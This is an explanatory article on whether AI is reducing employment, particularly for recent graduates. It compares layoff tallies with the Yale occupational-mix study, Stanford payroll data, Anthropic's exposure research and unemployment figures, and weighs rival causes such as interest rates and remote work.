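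Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are a poor guide to what the technology is doing, because a few large employers can dominate a single month and companies' preferred explanations change. The 97% fall over five months doesn't mean AI became that much worse at replacing people. AI had been the most common reason employers gave for cuts in 2026 until "market and economic conditions" overtook it. Even so, AI is clearly a much more common explanation than it was when Nolan wrote her August articles.

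Employers can also mean different things when they blame AI for job cuts. Salesforce replaced customer-service staff with software. Meta cut 600 people from the division that builds its AI, and Fortune listed this among AI-linked layoffs. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, said in April 2026 that AI was taking "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing the jobs. A company that dismisses people to pay for data centers is cutting jobs because of AI, even though AI isn't doing their work.

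Companies can also blame AI to make their cuts look better, which Fortune (2026) called "AI washing". They may have less reason to do so now. Goldman analysts found that share prices fell by an average of 2% after recent layoff announcements, including those that companies attributed to AI, according to Slashdot's *Wall Street Has Stopped Rewarding 'Strategic' Layoffs*. Still, an executive might reasonably expect investors to react even worse to an admission of weak sales. If AI had taken over the work, the remaining staff should be getting more done, but Wilkins (2026) notes in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that there is little evidence of this.

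Some employers play down AI's role in job cuts. When Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven", though he had warned earlier that year that AI would let Amazon manage with fewer people. Companies may not want to alarm their staff or customers. Probably more often, they don't have to give a reason because, like Klarna, they don't replace people who leave.

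The timing of layoffs can also hide AI's role. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A company that learned in a good year that it could manage with fewer people might cut jobs in a bad one and blame the economy, perhaps sincerely.

A survey of 750 American finance chiefs also suggests the tallies are too low. NewsQuantified, an investors' news feed, reported that their answers, scaled up to the whole economy, implied about 502,000 job losses from AI in 2026, compared with 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI the year before. The gap is partly a difference in definition, because the finance chiefs were describing plans and may have included posts they intended to leave empty.

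Economists' estimates of the total effect support the same conclusion. Goldman put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026. Edwards (2026) reported in *AI is killing 10,000-plus jobs per month* that Pantheon Macroeconomics, a research firm, put it above 10,000 in October. Both figures are about twice Goldman's average monthly count of layoffs that employers attributed to AI. If the estimates are right, employers leave more AI job losses unattributed than they wrongly blame on AI.

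Even an accurate count of layoffs would be weak evidence about beginners' job prospects, because only people who already have jobs can be laid off. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers 35 and older are hurt most. This is compatible with Nolan's account, since a company can dismiss older staff and also stop hiring graduates, but it means that "AI-driven layoffs" was the wrong phrase for the problem she was describing.

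Job openings are a better measure. Ronnie Walker, another Goldman economist, reviewed third-quarter results and earnings calls from nearly all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Fortune (2025) reported that he found companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut openings more sharply that year than the others. Those companies might have cut back anyway, and Walker found no relationship between exposure to AI and jobs in the economy as a whole.

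## The case that jobs data show no AI disruption so far

Walker's finding about the whole economy agrees with a study that Nolan had covered on 2 October 2025, the day after Yale's Budget Lab published it. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution and two colleagues asked whether the jobs Americans do had changed unusually fast since ChatGPT came out. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They found no economy-wide disruption they could tie to AI, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025).

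### Measuring a change in the occupational mix

The researchers measured change with a *dissimilarity index*. To calculate it, take each occupation's share of all workers at the start and at the end, find the difference, ignore whether it is a rise or a fall, add up the differences for all occupations, and halve the total. An invented economy with three occupations shows how it works:

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share 33 months later | Size of the change |
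|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| Programmers | 30% | 29% | 1 point |
| Nurses | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

The changes add up to 10 points, and half of that gives an index of 5%. Halving the total avoids double counting, since the five points nurses gained are the five that clerks and programmers lost. At least 5 in every 100 workers would have to change occupations to restore the original mix.

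The index measures how much the mix of occupations changed, although Urwin (2025), in *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI*, describes it as the share of workers who changed occupations. If a clerk and a nurse swapped careers, the mix would stay the same. The index can't identify a cause, so the researchers needed a comparison. According to Money (2025), they repeated the calculation for periods starting in 1984 for computers, 1996 for the internet, and 2016, when no such technology arrived.

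In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the mix of jobs changed slightly faster than over the same span in the earlier periods. But the change had already sped up during 2021, so ChatGPT can't have started that. The industries with the biggest shifts, such as information and finance, had also begun changing before ChatGPT.

The historical comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because the two periods start at different stages of each technology's spread. The computer period begins several years after IBM started selling its personal computer in 1981, while the AI period begins on the day a product was released. If AI spreads the way computers did, most of its effect on the occupational mix would come after the months in the study. This weakens any prediction about the next ten years based on the study, though the researchers said they weren't making one.

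### Exposed jobs and recent graduates

The researchers then sorted occupations into three groups by exposure, using OpenAI's estimates of how many of an occupation's tasks ChatGPT could speed up substantially. Each group's share of workers, including that of the most exposed group, stayed roughly the same. The researchers also found no signs of displaced workers among the unemployed. On average, 25–35% of the tasks in unemployed people's previous jobs were exposed, and the figure was no higher among those who had been out of work for longer.

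The researchers used Anthropic's records of Claude use to see what people actually do with AI. These records are heavy on programming and have no data for many tasks. The share of workers in occupations where people use Claude mainly for automation is either about 70% or in the low single digits, depending on how one treats the missing tasks. That range is too wide to support a firm conclusion in either direction.

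There was only faint evidence that AI had affected recent graduates. The researchers found that the occupations of graduates aged 20–24 and those aged 25–34 had become slightly less alike. According to Urwin, the index measuring this difference mostly stayed between 30% and 33%. The small increase could be an early effect of AI, but a weak job market also pushes beginners into different work, and the researchers warned that the sample was small.

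Nolan described this partly as a comparison of unemployment rates, but Datamation and Urwin both describe it as a comparison of occupations, which leaves out graduates who haven't found work.

### Nolan's reading of the study

The clearest judgment in Nolan's newsletter is that anxiety about AI's effect on today's labor market is "still largely speculative". She attributed it to "the new data", and Urwin quotes the words "largely speculative" from the study itself. Nolan presumably agreed, since she raised no objection, but the sentence is better evidence of the researchers' view than of hers.

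She recalled how slowly computers spread through offices and argued that three years is too short to expect broad effects, even if AI eventually changes work more than computers did. She also thought that executives who "wait and see" could make hiring sluggish without AI having automated anybody's job. That is a fair distinction, but a graduate who isn't hired because a company is waiting to see what AI can do has still, in a sense, lost out because of AI.

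Nolan wrote that AI's effect on workers could become more direct as models improve and companies get better at using them. She pointed to GDPval, an OpenAI test on which the best models at the time matched or outperformed human experts on roughly half of the professional tasks.

In October, Nolan wrote that claims of AI keeping recent graduates out of work "aren't entirely supported by the new data", and that their troubles were more likely part of a generally weak market. Seven weeks earlier, a headline on her reporting had described AI as "gutting" the next generation of talent. She didn't say whether she had changed her mind. The difference may simply reflect her sources, since she relied heavily on employers, consultants and business-school academics in August and on a national survey in October. A few large companies can cut junior hiring drastically without much effect on a national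 survey.

"Our paper does not say there's been no impact," Kinder, one of the researchers, told Roytburg (2025) in *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real*, which Fortune published on the same day as Nolan's newsletter. Kinder said their method could tell whether the house was on fire but would miss a fire on the kitchen stove. In their Brookings article, the researchers wrote that their results were consistent with evidence that AI may be contributing to unemployment among people early in their careers. The best-known evidence of that kind was a Stanford study from August 2025, which Roytburg discussed but Nolan's newsletter didn't mention.

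### Young workers in the Stanford payroll data

The occupational mix can stay stable even when beginners lose many jobs. For example, a workforce of 100 might include 30 programmers, 6 of them under 26. If employers hired fewer beginners and more experienced people, the number of young programmers might fall to 4 while the number of older ones rose from 24 to 26. Programmers would still be 30% of the workforce, so the dissimilarity index wouldn't change, even though a third of the jobs for young programmers had gone.

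To look for this, the Stanford economists split workers by age and occupation, using payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers. The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), with data through June 2026, found no widespread job displacement across the economy, which agrees with Yale. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

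Part of the 19% gap comes from job growth in the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives growth rates for a related sample of 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers with identifiable occupations in November 2022. Since then, employment of early-career workers has fallen by 3.8% a year in exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. By April 2026, those rates would add up to a fall of about 12% and a rise of about 7%, so the rise accounts for more than a third of the gap.

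Some of the growth in less exposed occupations may come from people who couldn't find work in more exposed ones. When a graduate who can't find work as a programmer becomes a home health aide, employment falls in an exposed occupation and rises in a less exposed one. This widens the gap between the two, even though the graduate has a job. It is still a real loss for someone who trained as a programmer, but it is different from unemployment.

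The whole shortfall is also small relative to the national workforce. Early-career workers held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford sample. If two-thirds of them worked in the more exposed occupations, as workers in general did, a 19% shortfall would equal about 0.9% of all jobs. The occupational mix changes every year, so a shift of that size would be easy to miss, and the Stanford and Yale results can both be right.

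The gap has been growing. Measured the same way, it was about 15% in July 2025, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu. The 16% in the November 2025 version of the paper isn't comparable, because the economists had adjusted that figure for whatever else was happening at each firm.

The economists also added caveats in 2026. The gap shrinks when they take workers' education into account, and part of it began before generative AI was in wide use. It is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. After the economists improved their data processing, the adjusted results also depended more on how they set up the statistical model. They describe the gap but do not claim to measure AI's effect.

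The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment of young workers has fallen or grown slowly in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, but it found no clear pattern where people mostly work through tasks with Claude. This difference does point toward AI, since one would expect it if AI were taking over beginners' work, though the occupations where people hand over whole tasks may have other things in common.

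### Interest rates and other possible causes

The main rival explanation is interest rates. The Federal Reserve raised them steeply from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and companies that pay more interest have less to spend on staff. The Stanford economists replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. To explain that, higher rates would have to hurt young programmers much more than older programmers, and more than young people in other jobs. That could happen, since an employer short of money may well stop hiring beginners first, particularly in an industry that grew fast when borrowing was cheap.

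The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, according to a study of unemployment insurance records from 2015 to 2024 that Nemecek described for the innovation-policy group SSTI. After the release, the risk mostly leveled off at the higher rate. This timing fits interest rates better than AI, but people who have never held a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so the records leave out many of the graduates this debate is about. The records also end before the period in which the Stanford gap widened to 19%.

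Remote work may also explain the decline in junior hiring, because the jobs that AI can help with can often be done from home, where beginners are harder to train. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites work by Lambert and Schindler in which exposure to remote work accounts for the decline. In the 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and his coauthors had found that their result held when they left out jobs people can do remotely. Economists haven't settled this disagreement.

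If AI is the cause, one would expect firms that use it to cut junior staff more than firms that don't. The research on this points in three directions:

- In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that hadn't.
- In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age as the Stanford economists, but it had no connection with whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.
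- Ramp, the business-card company, found that the firms spending most on AI had increased entry-level hiring by 12% over two years, as Herrera (2026), in *AI Is changing work faster than the data can keep up*, reported.

The heaviest AI spenders in Ramp's data were mostly small firms, many already growing fast, so their hiring may not show much about how AI would affect a large bank. The Danish result is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that young workers are being held back by something common to occupations exposed to AI rather than by each employer's own use of it.

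### Anthropic's exposure paper and McCrory's argument

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure they call *observed exposure*, which counts the tasks people use Claude for at work. Angelo reported that AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in computer and math occupations, but Claude covered only 33%. AI could also authorize a pharmacy to refill a prescription, for example, but the researchers hadn't seen Claude doing it. The 33% leaves out tasks that people do only with other companies' models, so it probably understates overall AI use.

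Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. They said their method would clearly detect a doubling of unemployment from 3% to 6% in the most exposed quarter of occupations, but it could miss a much smaller rise. They also found that young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022. That result was only just statistically significant, so chance remains a plausible explanation, though it is in the same direction as the Stanford study's finding.

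McCrory made a broader case in a July 2026 essay that Lichtenberg covered for Fortune. Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and the share of Americans of prime working age with a job was close to its highest level in decades. Using newer government data, he again found that unemployment hadn't risen more among people whose tasks Claude is often used to automate than among other workers. He acknowledged that hiring of young people in roles highly exposed to AI had weakened over the past year.

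He attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. No occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue has all its tasks handled by Claude, and people still have to direct the work and catch mistakes. This is a good reason to doubt that whole occupations will disappear soon, but employers may still need fewer workers in them.

McCrory doesn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher by mid-2027, "at least not because of AI". The qualification makes his forecast hard to refute, since economists would probably disagree about the cause of any rise.

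### Why the studies differ

The Yale and Stanford studies both used exposure scores that OpenAI researchers helped develop, so the choice of which jobs count as exposed explains little of their disagreement. The studies differ more in whom they studied and what they counted.

| Study | Data | Young people studied | Compared with | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale and Brookings | Household survey | Graduates aged 20–24 | Graduates aged 25–34 | Which occupations they held |
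| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records | Workers aged 22–25 in exposed jobs | Workers of the same age in less exposed jobs | How many had such jobs |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Government jobs data and Claude usage | Young workers in exposed jobs | The same kind of workers in 2022 | How many started such jobs |
| Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* | Household survey | Recent graduates | Older graduates, and young people without a degree | How many were unemployed |

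Payroll records are detailed enough to follow 25-year-old programmers from month to month, which a household survey can't do reliably. But the Stanford sample isn't representative of American employers, and the economists excluded firms that opened or closed during the study period. A household survey covers the whole country, including people without jobs, but has few recent graduates in it.

Fairlie and Wu had the newest data, from June to August 2026, when that year's graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to either comparison group. When they added people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

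A Census Bureau working paper from the same month, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found worse outcomes for graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. The two papers could both be right, because the unemployment rate that Fairlie and Wu measured doesn't count computer science graduates as unemployed if they take a job in a shop or go back to university. A decline confined to certain subjects also looks smaller in an average of all graduates.

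Yale's result for the workforce as a whole has held up. Rogelberg's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the Budget Lab again found that the occupational mix was changing too slowly to suggest a major upheaval, and that people from exposed jobs weren't staying unemployed for longer. A follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn found no relationship between AI exposure and total employment, even after accounting for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reported the same finding from a Yale analysis dated 14 October 2026.

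Other Fortune reporters wrote about most of these later studies. Nolan came closest to covering them in her September 2026 newsletter, where she interpreted the data as a sign of slow change for now. She had taken much the same position in October 2025.

### What 4.0% unemployment can show

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). It had been 4.4% in February and 4.2% in June. These figures are far below the 10–20% that Amodei warned of, and they are strong evidence that AI hasn't yet put large numbers of Americans out of work.

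The unemployment rate is much less informative about beginners. It counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work and available for it, and it counts anyone with any job as employed. It can also stay low when employers create very few jobs, as long as the number of people looking for work isn't growing. Gimbel told Roytburg in 2025 that an aging population and falling immigration were among the biggest forces in the labor market. In November 2026, payrolls fell by 6,000 from the month before, and unemployment was still only 4.0%.

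Hiring is therefore the better place to look for early effects, and Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's influence may be appearing there instead of in unemployment. Gimbel expects the next big test to come with a recession, when companies that need to save money would have more reason to adopt AI widely. She would then look for large changes in the mix of occupations and longer unemployment among people from jobs exposed to AI.
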